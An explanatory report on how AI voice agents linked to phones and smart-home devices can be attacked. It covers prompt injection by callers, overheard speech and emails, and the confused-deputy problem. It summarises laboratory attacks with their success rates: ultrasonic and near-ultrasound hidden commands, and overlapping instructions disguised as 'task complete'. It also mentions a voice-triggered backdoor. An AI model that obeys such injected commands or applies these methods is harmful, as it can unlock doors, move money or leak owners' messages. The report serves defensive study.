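# Security risks and safeguards when AI agents are connected to telephones, speech and devices

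## How a language model is connected to phones, speech and devices

A voice agent is a system in which a language model converses by speech and can use software tools. These tools might dial a phone number, send a message, turn up the heating or lock a door. Businesses use voice agents to take restaurant bookings and answer customer-service lines. Some people run one as a personal assistant they can phone from the car.

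Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email, place calls and unlock the front door. A stranger could phone it and ask it to open the door, or put the same request in an email that the assistant will later summarise. Either way, the request reaches the same model that takes the owner's orders. Whether the door opens depends on how the model treats the request and on what the surrounding software lets it do. Any safeguard has to act somewhere between the stranger's request and the lock.

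### An incoming call

The caller dials an ordinary number. A phone provider such as Twilio or Telnyx operates that number and converts the call into internet traffic using SIP (Session Initiation Protocol), the standard way to set up, transfer and end phone calls over the internet. The sound travels separately as a stream of audio data. The agent's developer rents a connection called a SIP trunk from the provider and tells the provider where to send the calls.

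The call can go to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which documents the remaining steps for developers. When the call arrives, OpenAI notifies the developer's server with a web request called a webhook. The webhook contains an identifier for the call and some of the SIP headers, including the number the caller presents and the number they dialled. The server then accepts or rejects the call. If it accepts, it also specifies the model, voice, instructions and tools. The developer has therefore largely determined what actions a caller could trigger by speaking before the conversation begins.

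The webhook's cryptographic signature shows that the message came from OpenAI, but it does not verify the caller. OpenAI tells developers to treat the headers as "untrusted caller metadata, not authorization". Yet the sample server on the same page accepts every call whose webhook has a valid signature, without checking the caller's number. That is reasonable for a starter example or for a support line, which has to take calls from strangers. But if a developer copied the code for a private assistant that controls a door lock, the assistant would accept calls from anyone.

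The conversation starts once the server accepts the call. In the simplest design, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text and the language model reads the text. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives details such as a date or a phone number. The developer's software runs the function and returns the result, the model writes a sentence about it, and a speech synthesiser reads the sentence to the caller. This repeats until someone hangs up or the agent transfers the call. In *OpenAI Realtime SIP Integration*, a guide from another phone provider, Bandwidth, the AI agent answers first and then passes the caller to a person.

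The model outputs a request as text in an agreed format, and ordinary software either carries out the request or rejects it. Because the model has no direct access to a lock or phone line, software outside the model can enforce a limit on the agent, called a permission boundary.

Each key on a phone produces its own combination of tones, a system called DTMF, and equipment at the other end can recognise which key was pressed. With GPT-Live, OpenAI's newest family of voice models, the developer's server receives a separate notice for each key the caller presses. The server could therefore check a PIN without involving the model. Sending tones is also an action with its own consequences, because an agent can use them to navigate a phone menu or enter an account number.

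### An outgoing call

OpenClaw is open-source software that runs a personal AI agent on its owner's equipment. An optional phone extension gives the agent a tool called `voice_call`. According to OpenClaw's *Voice call security and interfaces*, the model can use it to start a call, speak, continue the conversation, send keypad tones, check the status and hang up. To start a call, the model outputs a request with an opening message and, optionally, a number to dial. OpenClaw sends this request to one of the providers named in its *Voice call plugin* (Twilio, Telnyx or Plivo), which places the call through the owner's account.

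The equivalent request to OpenAI has more parts: the destination, the username and password for the SIP trunk, the caller ID (the number shown to the person receiving the call), and the model's instructions. OpenAI must first enable outgoing calls for the developer's organisation. A successful response means only that the session exists; later notices indicate that the phone is ringing, that someone has answered, or that the call has failed. The phone rings for at most three minutes, and a connected call can last up to two hours. OpenAI warns developers against retrying automatically when a request times out. Each request places a new call, so retrying after a network fault could make the same phone ring twice.

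Neither request includes the reason the model chose that number. To the phone provider, a call the owner asked for looks identical to one prompted by a sentence in a stranger's email. Any check to tell them apart has to happen before the request reaches the provider.

OpenClaw lets the owner attach a brief to an outgoing call. According to OpenClaw's *Voice call realtime and streaming*, the brief can set out the task, the facts the voice model may share and what it may agree to. By default, the model may share only its identity and may not agree to payments or extra commitments. These defaults are sensible, but the model receives the brief as text. The software enforces a maximum call length, while the other limits appear to be instructions that work only as reliably as the model follows them.

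### Text first, or sound all the way through

The steps above apply to a chain of three parts that converts speech to text, passes the text to a language model, and converts the reply to speech. The main alternative is a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. Developers care about the choice mostly because it affects speed and naturalness. It also affects what an owner can reconstruct after something goes wrong, if the only evidence is a text log.

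OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* suggests the chain for developers who want to see each stage. They can store the transcript, run policy checks before the model responds, and generate speech only once the software has an approved answer. LiveKit, which makes tools for building voice agents, recommends the chain as the default for most agents in production.

A chain's log can hold the exact words that the language model received, but it lacks the sound. Transcription drops the tone of voice, the background noise and usually any sign of who was speaking, so a request from the owner and a request from a television behind the owner can produce the same text. Someone reading the log could see which instruction the model followed but not who gave it.

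Some language models take in audio directly. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in audio agents, distinguishes two ways of building such a model. In the first, an encoder turns sound into numerical representations, which a learned adaptor passes to the language model. In the second, the model processes sound as discrete units in the same sequence as its words. Neither design needs a transcript, so any transcript is a by-product.

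In OpenAI's Realtime service, which works this way, a separate speech recognition model transcribes the user's words, and according to OpenAI the transcript may diverge from the voice model's interpretation. Transcription is off by default, and OpenAI describes it as guidance to the content of the audio "rather than precisely what the model heard". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example from an insurance call in which the transcript read "I had otoo accident", but the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. That error was harmless, but a voice model could in principle act on words that the transcriber had dropped.

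*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack in which someone tampers with a model before its owner installs it, so that its behaviour changes when a particular person speaks. The trigger is the person's voice, not their words, so a transcript would not reveal it. This is a narrower threat than a stranger on the phone, because the attacker must first get access to the model.

Some evidence suggests that the two designs differ less in practice than on paper. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with chains built on the same underlying language model. Billa found that the literal transcript emerged in the speech models' intermediate layers, and that the models needed those text representations to do their tasks. Billa concludes that, for most deployed uses, current speech models are expensive chains. They also handled noise worse than the chains did,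 and their advantages on clean audio reversed by up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech. This makes it more plausible that a transcript captures most of what matters in an ordinary call. It is weaker evidence about audio that an attacker has designed to be unusual, and the work predates GPT-Live by several months.

GPT-Live combines the two designs. The voice model listens and speaks at the same time, which engineers call full duplex, and passes harder work to a second model in the background. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) notes that at launch the voice models had no broad access to tools except through the models they delegate to. In one of the two available modes, the developer's own software does the delegated work. The voice model signals that it needs help but doesn't describe the task, so the software has to work out what the user wants from the transcript, which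 OpenAI cautions may contain mistakes. The software may therefore act on different words from those the voice model heard.

During long calls, the model can lose details from earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* gives the model's working context as 128,000 tokens (the small units into which models divide their input), some of them audio tokens that never appear in the transcript. When the context is more than 90% full, the service starts a replacement voice engine, which receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, made up of recent messages and usually a summary of older ones. The summary might leave out something that the owner refused half an hour earlier. OpenAI advises developers to keep confirmed actions and other important facts in their own software.

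### Devices, and what products offered in late 2026

Software connects home devices to a model much as it connects a phone line, by presenting each device as a function that the model can call. In the simulated home of *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a laboratory study of overlapping speech, switching off the burglar alarm took one function call with the name of the sensor and the value "false". A call to play a song looks much the same, and nothing in the format marks one function as more dangerous than another unless the developer adds it.

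*Gemini for Home*, Google's launch announcement for the assistant that replaces Google Assistant on its speakers and displays, says users can control home devices in everyday language. A user can ask the assistant in one sentence to turn on every light except those in the kitchen and lock the front door. They can also describe an automation, such as locking up every day at sunset, and the assistant creates it. An automation keeps running after the conversation ends, so an unwanted one would be more troublesome than a single unwanted command. Google's door examples include locking doors and checking locks, but not unlocking them. The assistant also describes what the cameras show, such as a delivery driver leaving a package on the porch, so people outside the house can affect the model's input. Google launched these features through an early-access programme. Amazon's Alexa+, announced in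 February 2025, also controls home devices.

OpenAI made GPT-Live the default voice of ChatGPT in July 2026. A more capable text model handles difficult requests in the background. Developers got access in September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) advertises phone agents for uses ranging from restaurant reservations to customer support, at five cents a minute for the voice layer. Yelp uses the model to answer calls about reservations and food orders.

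OpenClaw gives its owner the widest choice of settings, and so the most ways to misconfigure it. During a live call, the voice model can consult the owner's regular agent. One setting limits that agent to reading files, searching the web and looking things up in its memory. Another lets it use all its normal tools, and a third disables the consultation. One word in a configuration file can therefore determine whether the phone line gives access to a search engine or to most of the owner's accounts and data.

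Incoming calls to OpenClaw are off by default, according to its *Voice call TTS and inbound calls*. An owner who turns them on can restrict them to an allowlist of numbers, but OpenClaw calls this a "low-assurance" screen because it relies on caller ID. For several kinds of voice session, OpenClaw also requires a fresh spoken confirmation before the agent sends messages, controls connected devices or takes other high-impact actions.

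These protections matter more than they would in a product built for the public, because OpenClaw's security guidance assumes a single trusted operator for each installation and does not claim to keep hostile users of the same agent apart. A phone number fits that assumption poorly, since other people can dial it. Telnyx's *Call your OpenClaw agent like calling a person*, a sales page for a service that gives such an agent a number, says the agent can use its tools during a call. One of its suggested projects is a voice interface for home automation "that works from any phone".

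### Why a stranger's words can work as commands

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It is direct when the attacker speaks or writes to the model, as when a stranger calls and asks it to open the door. It is indirect when the instruction is in content that the model reads or overhears, such as an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a voice from a loudspeaker in the same room. Researchers have used calendar invitations this way against Google's Gemini.

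The weakness arises because a language model processes all its input as one long sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the owner's request, the text of an email and the result of the last tool call. Developers can label the parts, and OpenAI's voice service has separate labels for the developer, the user and the assistant. Companies also train their models to give more weight to text under some labels than others. But the labels are part of the same input, and the extra weight is a tendency the model has learned from examples. The model usually follows that tendency, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it doesn't.

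Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending a user's data through a separate slot, whose contents the database never executes. Language models have no such slot, and it would be hard to add one without losing much of what makes them useful, because owners often want an assistant to act on what it reads. An owner might reasonably say, "Do what the plumber's email asks and ring to confirm the time." A blanket rule against following instructions in emails would prevent the assistant from doing this. The model has to judge whether a particular instruction falls within what the owner meant, and the email's wording does not settle that.

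Outside content is even harder to label when it arrives as speech. An email comes through a known tool, so the software can label it as outside content, but a microphone or phone line delivers everything as one stream, with no separate label for a second voice. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can perceive a sound correctly without knowing where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether the speaker had any authority over it. Consistent with this, OpenAI advises developers to keep trusted instructions separate from user messages and factual results, and to enforce permissions and required confirmations in their own code.

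## How outside speech or text can gain the power to act

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the bills.

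The compiler had permission to write to that file and the customer did not, but the compiler's request to the operating system didn't show on whose behalf it was writing. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. The same can happen to an assistant that only summarises email. A malicious email can do little more than spoil the summary, but if the owner later connects the assistant to a door lock, such an email could cause it to unlock the door.

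Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply such a token, and no customer would hold one for the billing file.

This works because a compiler can keep the customer's authority separate from its own. A language model has more trouble doing so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the original case: the model's decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt; people, software and outside services each hold part of the authority; and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler received an explicit file name. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, also describes a different kind of confusion. In the classic case, it is unclear whom the program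 is serving, but a language model can be serving only its owner and still mistake a web page's instructions for part of what the owner wanted.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), concludes that language models are "inherently confusable" and that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not remove it. On this view, designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. That seems the right assumption for deciding which tools to connect, though it doesn't indicate how likely a successful injection is.

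Much then depends on what the software does with the model's tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose which tools the model can use, but none, by default, checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. Checking the format of those values doesn't fill the gap, because a premium-rate phone number is also validly formatted.

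### From sound to action

The survey by Wang and colleagues sets out a "sensing-to-action" model, which follows a sound from the microphone to its effect on the world. Four of its six areas follow the order of events:

- Acoustic sensing is the capture of sound. Attacks here include commands carried by ultrasound, which people cannot hear.
- Provenance and authority covers who produced the sound, whom they were addressing and what they may command.
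- State and reasoning covers what the agent does with the words, including what it stores. An instruction saved to memory can outlast the conversation and later affect someone else in the household.
- Tool and action execution covers the tool calls and their effects.

The other two areas apply throughout. Edge–cloud runtime covers how work is divided between a local device and remote servers. For instance, a backup path for internet outages might skip a confirmation that the normal path requires. Lifecycle transformation covers changes to the model before or after installation, such as the tampering in *You Are the Trigger*.

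The model's central distinction is between hearing an instruction correctly and knowing who gave it, to whom, and with what authority. Wang and colleagues turn this into a definition of failure. From the sound and its context c, the system estimates the source ŝ and the addressee d̂. A policy P takes those estimates, together with the requested operation u and the context, and returns 1 to permit the operation or 0 to refuse it:

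â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

Putting the true source and addressee into the same policy gives a\*, the answer the system should have reached:

a\* = P(s\*, d\*, u, c)

A security failure occurs when the system permits an action (â = 1) that the policy would have refused had it received the correct facts (a\* = 0). Suppose the policy unlocks the door only for the owner, and only when the owner is speaking to the agent. The system can wrongly unlock the door if it mistakes a recording of the owner's voice for the owner (the wrong source), or if the owner tells a visitor to "just unlock it and come in" and the system takes this as a command to the agent (the wrong addressee).

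Because the same policy appears in both equations, the definition covers mistakes about people but does not cover a careless policy. If the owner's policy lets any caller open the door, a stranger who phones and then walks in does not count as a failure. The definition also assumes that the agent consults a policy.

Researchers have built tests that separate whether speech is addressed to the assistant from whether the speaker has authority over the requested action. One part of *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) uses 395 recordings in which the same voice speaks once to the assistant and once to someone nearby. Only the addressee changes, so recognising the voice does not help. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests authority by having one person ask for an action that another person controls. The assistant should go ahead if the person in control has approved the action, refuse if they have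 rejected it, and check with them if they are undecided.

An agent can also misidentify who is making a request when there is no attacker. In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people sharing one voice agent. They note that tool frameworks accept whichever requester the agent names, without verifying the speaker. In one restaurant conversation, a guest with no access to any tool asked for the party size. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live attributed the request to a guest who did have access and looked up the reservation under that guest's identity. Depending on the agent, 22% to 72% of the conversations with tools included at least one unauthorised tool call.

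*Voice Agents: From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency* (Kele Xu, Qisheng Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute. The system can still drop a mistaken interpretation before that point, but afterwards other parts of the system may already be acting on it. The system should therefore check authority at or before the boundary, with speaker recognition as only one input to that check.

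### Four routes

An outsider needs only the agent's phone number to call and speak to it, and can reword a request that fails. The caller is clearly addressing the agent, but it may be unclear who they are and what they are allowed to ask for. If the owner never uses the line, the software can treat everything on it as coming from outside and restrict the whole call.

The microphone that picks up the owner's voice also picks up bystanders and recordings. It is then unclear who is speaking, whether the words are meant for the agent, and whether the speaker has the authority to instruct it. An attacker can be far from the house and still reach the agent through a television or video call.

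Text that the agent reads can make it place a call or speak. The attacker doesn't have to be present, but has to wait until the agent reads the text and can't respond if the attempt goes wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces how an email can trigger a payment. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which agent called it, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email. GPT-Live and OpenClaw can similarly hand work from the voice model to a second model with wider access to tools.

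Finally, the agent's own synthetic voice can command another voice-controlled device. The attacker first has to influence what the agent says, by phone, through the microphone or in a message, so this route extends an existing attack. There is less direct evidence for this route than for the others. Wang and colleagues discuss synthetic speech mainly as a way to impersonate someone, but they cite earlier work in which speech delivered remotely could trigger voice assistants with weak access controls. A device that obeys any voice in the room will probably also obey a synthetic one from an agent's loudspeaker.

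### A household agent

In a hypothetical home, an agent takes incoming calls and listens through a kitchen microphone. Its tools let it read messages, dial a number, speak through an indoor loudspeaker and unlock the front door. An older voice assistant within earshot opens the garage for anyone who asks.

*Homebot* (2026) describes a household agent that converts a spoken request into the same kind of message as a typed one, so both reach the same tools. Speaker verification, which compares a segment of speech with samples from enrolled members, is optional. One of its uses is to separate shared household information, such as schedules, from information specific to one member.

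*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies the smallest groups of participants able to bring about each outcome, such as deleting a file. A safeguard makes a difference only if it removes a way of reaching the outcome or requires another participant to take part. The paper applies this method to coding agents and finds that OpenCode's planning mode limits ordinary file editing, but the agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its standard mode because it can still run shell commands.

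The table below extends this approach to outsiders. It assumes the worst case, in which the model obeys any instruction that reaches it and no other software checks the call. "Garage" means the outsider can open the garage by making the agent speak to the older assistant.

| Set-up | Stranger who phones | Person or recording near the microphone | Sender of a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything connected | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage |
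| No unlock tool | Read, dial, speak, garage | Read, dial, speak, garage | Read, dial, speak, garage |
| No loudspeaker | Read, dial, unlock | Read, dial, unlock | Read, dial, unlock |
| No dialling | Read, speak, unlock, garage | Read, speak, unlock, garage | Read, speak, unlock, garage |
| No message reading | Dial, speak, unlock, garage | Dial, speak, unlock, garage | Nothing |
| No incoming calls | Nothing, unless the agent calls them | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage |
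| No microphone | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage | Nothing | Read, dial, speak, unlock, garage |

Removing a tool reduces what every outsider can make the agent do, while removing an input blocks the outsiders who rely on it. Reading messages is both a tool and an input, so removing it does both. An owner worried about burglary would need to remove the loudspeaker as well as the unlock tool, because an outsider could otherwise still use the loudspeaker to get the garage open.

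Dialling also lets whoever answers talk to the agent. A stranger whose calls the agent refuses could send a message asking it to ring them, then give further instructions by voice. Dialling can also send information out of the house. A caller who gets the agent to read the owner's messages hears them on the line, but someone who sends an email learns nothing from having the agent read the inbox unless it then calls them. Without the dialling tool, "read" in the last column is much less useful to the attacker.

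Narrower permission rules, such as an allowlist of numbers, can shorten these lists without removing a tool entirely. David C favours a simple principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent handling a stranger's email could then neither unlock the door nor make calls. Applied strictly, the principle would also stop the agent from phoning a plumber whose email the owner had asked it to act on. With overheard speech, the principle requires the system to detect that someone else is speaking, which it may fail to do.

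### What counts as a violation

The table includes some events that the owner might want, such as a call to the plumber. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines security by context, so the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. The definition requires four properties to hold at once.

- Task alignment: the user's goal is permissible, and the agent's actions as a whole still pursue it.
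- Action alignment: each individual action serves that goal.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind an action come from an authenticated source.
- Data isolation: information flows only where permissions allow.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarize the day's messages, and one message makes it unlock the door. This meets both conditions in Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection, because unlocking the door doesn't serve the task and the instruction came from an unauthenticated source. Reading the owner's messages to a stranger on the phone would violate data isolation.

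They use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where an authenticated user gets the agent to do something that only the agent has permission to do. In a household, a lodger who is allowed to turn on the lights might get the agent to read out the owner's messages. The lodger is closer to Hardy's Tymshare customer than an anonymous emailer is.

The paper's explanation and formula conflict in one case that matters for phone calls. In its example, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. The paper calls following this instruction a violation, even though paying serves the task, because only the user should choose the payment method. But the formula accepts an instruction if its source is authenticated *or* if the action serves the task. Since the formula separately requires every action to serve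 the task, any action that meets that requirement also meets the source condition, and the payment is allowed.

A phone number can raise the same problem as a payment method. An email about a repair might ask the agent to call a number to confirm the time. The call serves the task, so the formula could allow it even if the number is a premium-rate line. The stricter rule in the explanation would forbid the call, but it would also forbid calling an honest plumber on the number the plumber supplied. A workable rule probably has to check the number itself, and Mellafe Zuvic found that this kind of check was missing by default.

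### Possible attacks and likely ones

None of these models gives the chance that an attack will succeed. Chen and colleagues say their measure covers possible outcomes, "not their frequency". Two households with identical tables could face very different risks because they run different AI models. In text-only sandbox tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for flagship models. These figures count attempts, not breaches of real systems.

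The definition of a violation is also hard to apply because it requires establishing which input caused an action, which Siu and colleagues call an open problem in interpretability. Their framework assumes that an agent works for one authenticated user and waits for the result of each action before starting the next. A voice agent that is shared by a family and listens while it speaks may meet neither condition.

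Wang and colleagues found few studies that follow an attack from speech all the way to a real-world consequence. Most test a single component. The success rate for one stage doesn't show how often the whole attack would succeed, because a recording that fools the speech model may still fail to open a lock.

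## Laboratory tests of hidden and overlapping speech

Researchers made voice assistants obey hidden commands years before those assistants ran on language models. The early experiments exploited microphones and loudspeakers, while newer ones exploit the way a model interprets audio. Some of these attacks need special equipment close to the device and others need a copy of the model, which limits who could plausibly carry them out.

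### Ultrasound, near-ultrasound and a speaker that commands itself

Voice assistants filter out ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kHz. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, nevertheless used it to deliver spoken commands, by exploiting a small flaw in microphones. An ideal microphone would output a scaled copy of the incoming sound. A real one, with its amplifier, also adds a little distortion that depends on the square of the input:

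output = A × input + B × input²

Squaring a mixture of two tones creates new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 30 and 32 kHz, for example, produce one at 2 kHz, which is within the range of speech. An attacker can shift a whole spoken command into ultrasound so that these difference tones recreate it inside the microphone. The device's filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves real speech, which the speech recogniser processes correctly even though nobody in the room heard it.

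Zhang and colleagues tested ultrasonic attacks on seven speech recognition systems across 16 device models. Their attacks included starting a FaceTime video call on an iPhone and manipulating an Audi's navigation system. The ultrasonic loudspeaker had to be near the device, and a later survey, *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), gives the longest range as about 175 cm. In parallel work, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. An array of ultrasonic speakers extended the range to 7.6 metres, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

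*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes an attack that needs no special loudspeaker. The commands are placed between 16 and 22 kHz, which people hear poorly but ordinary loudspeakers can play. The microphone's distortion turns the signal back into speech, as in DolphinAttack. The attacker can be anywhere, but has to get the victim to play the sound through an app, a web page or a video. In one demonstration, a web page open on an iMac made a nearby Android phone unlock a smart lock.

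An attacker can also target a phone this way through its own loudspeaker, but the command has to be short because assistants mute or lower the loudspeaker once they recognise the wake word. The shortest delay Xia and colleagues measured before this happened was 0.77 seconds, long enough for "open the door". Some assistants check whose voice said the wake word, but the researchers knew of none that checked the voice giving the command.

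The iPhone 6 Plus resisted both kinds of attack at ordinary sound levels. Xia and colleagues traced this to a low-gain amplifier that added little distortion. But the same amplifier made the phone worse at picking up quiet speech. It recognised none of the softly spoken commands played from 20 cm or further away, while the iPhone X recognised all of them at 50 cm. A less sensitive microphone would therefore protect owners partly by failing to pick up speech, including their own.

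A simpler attack uses audible speech. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found that an Amazon Echo obeyed commands played through its own loudspeaker in a synthetic voice from Google's text-to-speech service. To play the commands, the attacker had to pair a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds, or get the owner to open a malicious radio app. This supports the concern that an agent's synthetic voice could command another device, although here the voice came from the device that obeyed it.

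The Echo normally lowers its volume when it hears its wake word, which cut off longer commands. The researchers found a flaw that kept the volume up and used it to switch off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, call a number of their choice in 11 of 15, and buy something in all five attempts. Without the flaw, they failed to dial a number with any of their best synthetic voices.

When the Echo asked for confirmation, the attacker could play a "yes" a few seconds later, so asking again through the same microphone added no protection. The attack would have failed if the Echo had required second-channel confirmation, which is approval through a route the conversation cannot alter, such as a fixed prompt on a locked phone. People within earshot were a better defence than the spoken question. In tests in three homes, everyone in the same room heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room did.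 Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity.

### Instructions laid over a user's speech

Older attacks had to wake the assistant first and were usually designed for times when nobody was talking to it. *Piggybacking on Perception*, published in July 2026, tests attacks in which someone else adds an instruction while the user is talking to an agent. The attacker has no access to the model or its settings and can only make sounds.

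The researchers wrote 200 pairs of harmless and malicious instructions covering eight scenarios, including finance, navigation and smart homes. They used synthetic voices to speak both instructions and disguised the malicious one in ten ways, producing 2,160 attack recordings. In one example, the user asked the agent to pay the water bill while the hidden instruction told it to agree to all transfer requests. The agent then set the transaction limit to "unlimited".

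Two of the ten methods are meant to be inaudible, and five distort the speech until it resembles noise or a faint whisper. The other three leave a voice that listeners can hear but may not understand, because it uses a foreign language, a dialect or an unusual speed. The researchers also boosted the hidden speech and compressed its timing so that it would compete with the user's voice.

Each malicious instruction began with a phrase that made it sound like the next step in the conversation. A claim that the previous task was complete worked best, with an average success rate of 60.79%, compared with 19.72% for an imitation of the model's own reasoning. This is another reason to keep facts such as whether a task is complete in the agent's software, where a voice cannot change them.

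The study tested 11 AI models as agents in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. The researchers recorded each agent's response and tool calls, with and without the hidden instruction, and another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whose instruction the agent had followed. The attack success rate, meaning the share of recordings in which the agent's observed behaviour followed the attacker, averaged 49.37% across all the models and was 69.10% for Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable. Because the tools were simulated, no attack moved real money or set off a real alarm. A real product might have asked for confirmation or refused the call, and the paper warns against assuming that every deployment would carry out the same action.

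The table shows the attack success rate for each method. The last column gives the average after the researchers added their own defence.

| Method | Intended effect on listeners | Average of 11 agents | Gemini 3 Pro | Average with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack (ultrasound) | Inaudible | 81.6% | 92.0% | 34.0% |
| Pulse | Hard to make out | 75.5% | 91.0% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | Audible, hard to follow | 72.4% | 90.5% | 29.0% |
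| High frequency | Inaudible | 70.6% | 86.5% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | Audible, hard to follow | 56.2% | 70.5% | 18.8% |
| Noise texture | Hard to make out | 49.0% | 74.0% | 6.2% |
| Changed speed | Audible, hard to follow | 42.3% | 78.5% | 20.4% |
| Spectral scramble | Hard to make out | 33.0% | 66.0% | 2.3% |
| Spectral inversion | Hard to make out | 7.6% | 26.0% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | Hard to make out | 5.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |

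The foreign-language result matters most for a household, because someone could carry out that attack without special equipment, by saying the words or playing them from a phone. The ultrasound figure is harder to apply there, because the main benchmark mixed the sounds digitally and so did not depend on a real microphone turning ultrasound into speech.

Of the 11 models tested, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average attack success rate, at 26.95%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model was near the middle at 49.60%. None was a GPT-Live model. The paper suggests that models with better hearing are more vulnerable because they can make out more of the hidden speech. Flash-Lite's result fits this explanation, since it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, and an agent that often fails to follow its owner's requests will often fail to follow an attacker's too.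 But Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed the most ordinary requests, 93.5%, and still had a below-average attack success rate of 45.10%, so good hearing does not seem to make every model equally vulnerable.

The hidden speech also reduced the share of user requests that agents completed, from about 76% to 25%. The whisper attack rarely achieved the attacker's goal, yet agents completed the user's request in only 23% of those recordings. An owner might therefore notice something wrong even when an attack failed, but if it succeeded, perhaps only after the harm was done.

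### Distance, angle and human listeners

The researchers also played the attacks through real loudspeakers. Inaudible attacks became noticeably less effective with distance, while attacks using audible but confusing speech weakened less. They tried the foreign-language attack on three more models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. This shows that the attack can work across a room, but the results don't give a reliable success rate because only one outcome is reported for each combination.

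In a more systematic test of angle, the researchers kept the attacking loudspeaker half a metre from the device and moved it from directly in front to a right angle, repeating each configuration 20 times. Average success fell from 69% to 28%. Some combinations of model and method still reached about 50% at a right angle, so an attacker would not always need to aim carefully.

In an analysis of 22,000 model runs, attacks worked about as well, or better, when they covered more of the user's speech. However, when the attack overlapped more than 75% of the speech, agents' completion rate for the user's own request was often below 20%.

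In the listener study, 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory spoke to a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with an assistant that can operate apps. They were aged 20 to 40 and had passed a hearing test. Each completed ten trials with each of the three groups of attacks, always asking the phone to check the weather and plan a route. They did not know when the hidden instruction would come or what form it would take.

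Volunteers rarely noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time. That rate better reflects how ultrasound works in practice than the 81.6% from the digital benchmark. Volunteers often noticed the distorted sounds but did not understand them. With dialects and similar speech, they could notice a voice without understanding its request. A larger and more varied group might respond differently, particularly if some members spoke the language or dialect used.

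In a separate demonstration on the same phone, a hidden command made the assistant start sharing the user's live location in a map app and text the link to the attacker. This is stronger evidence of harm than a sandbox result because the phone carried out the whole sequence. However, it is a single case, and the setting is a noisy office in the paper's text but a quiet one in its figure. The researchers reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not claim that either confirmed or fixed the problem.

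### Separating the voices

The researchers' defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), looks for a second speaker before the agent acts. It works in three steps:

1. A separation model splits the recording into the dominant voice and whatever remains, and ignores the remainder if it is very quiet.
2. A speaker-recognition model turns each part into a list of numbers describing the voice, and the software measures how similar the two lists are.
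3. Speech recognition transcribes the remainder to check whether it contains meaningful words, as opposed to laughter or a stray "uh".

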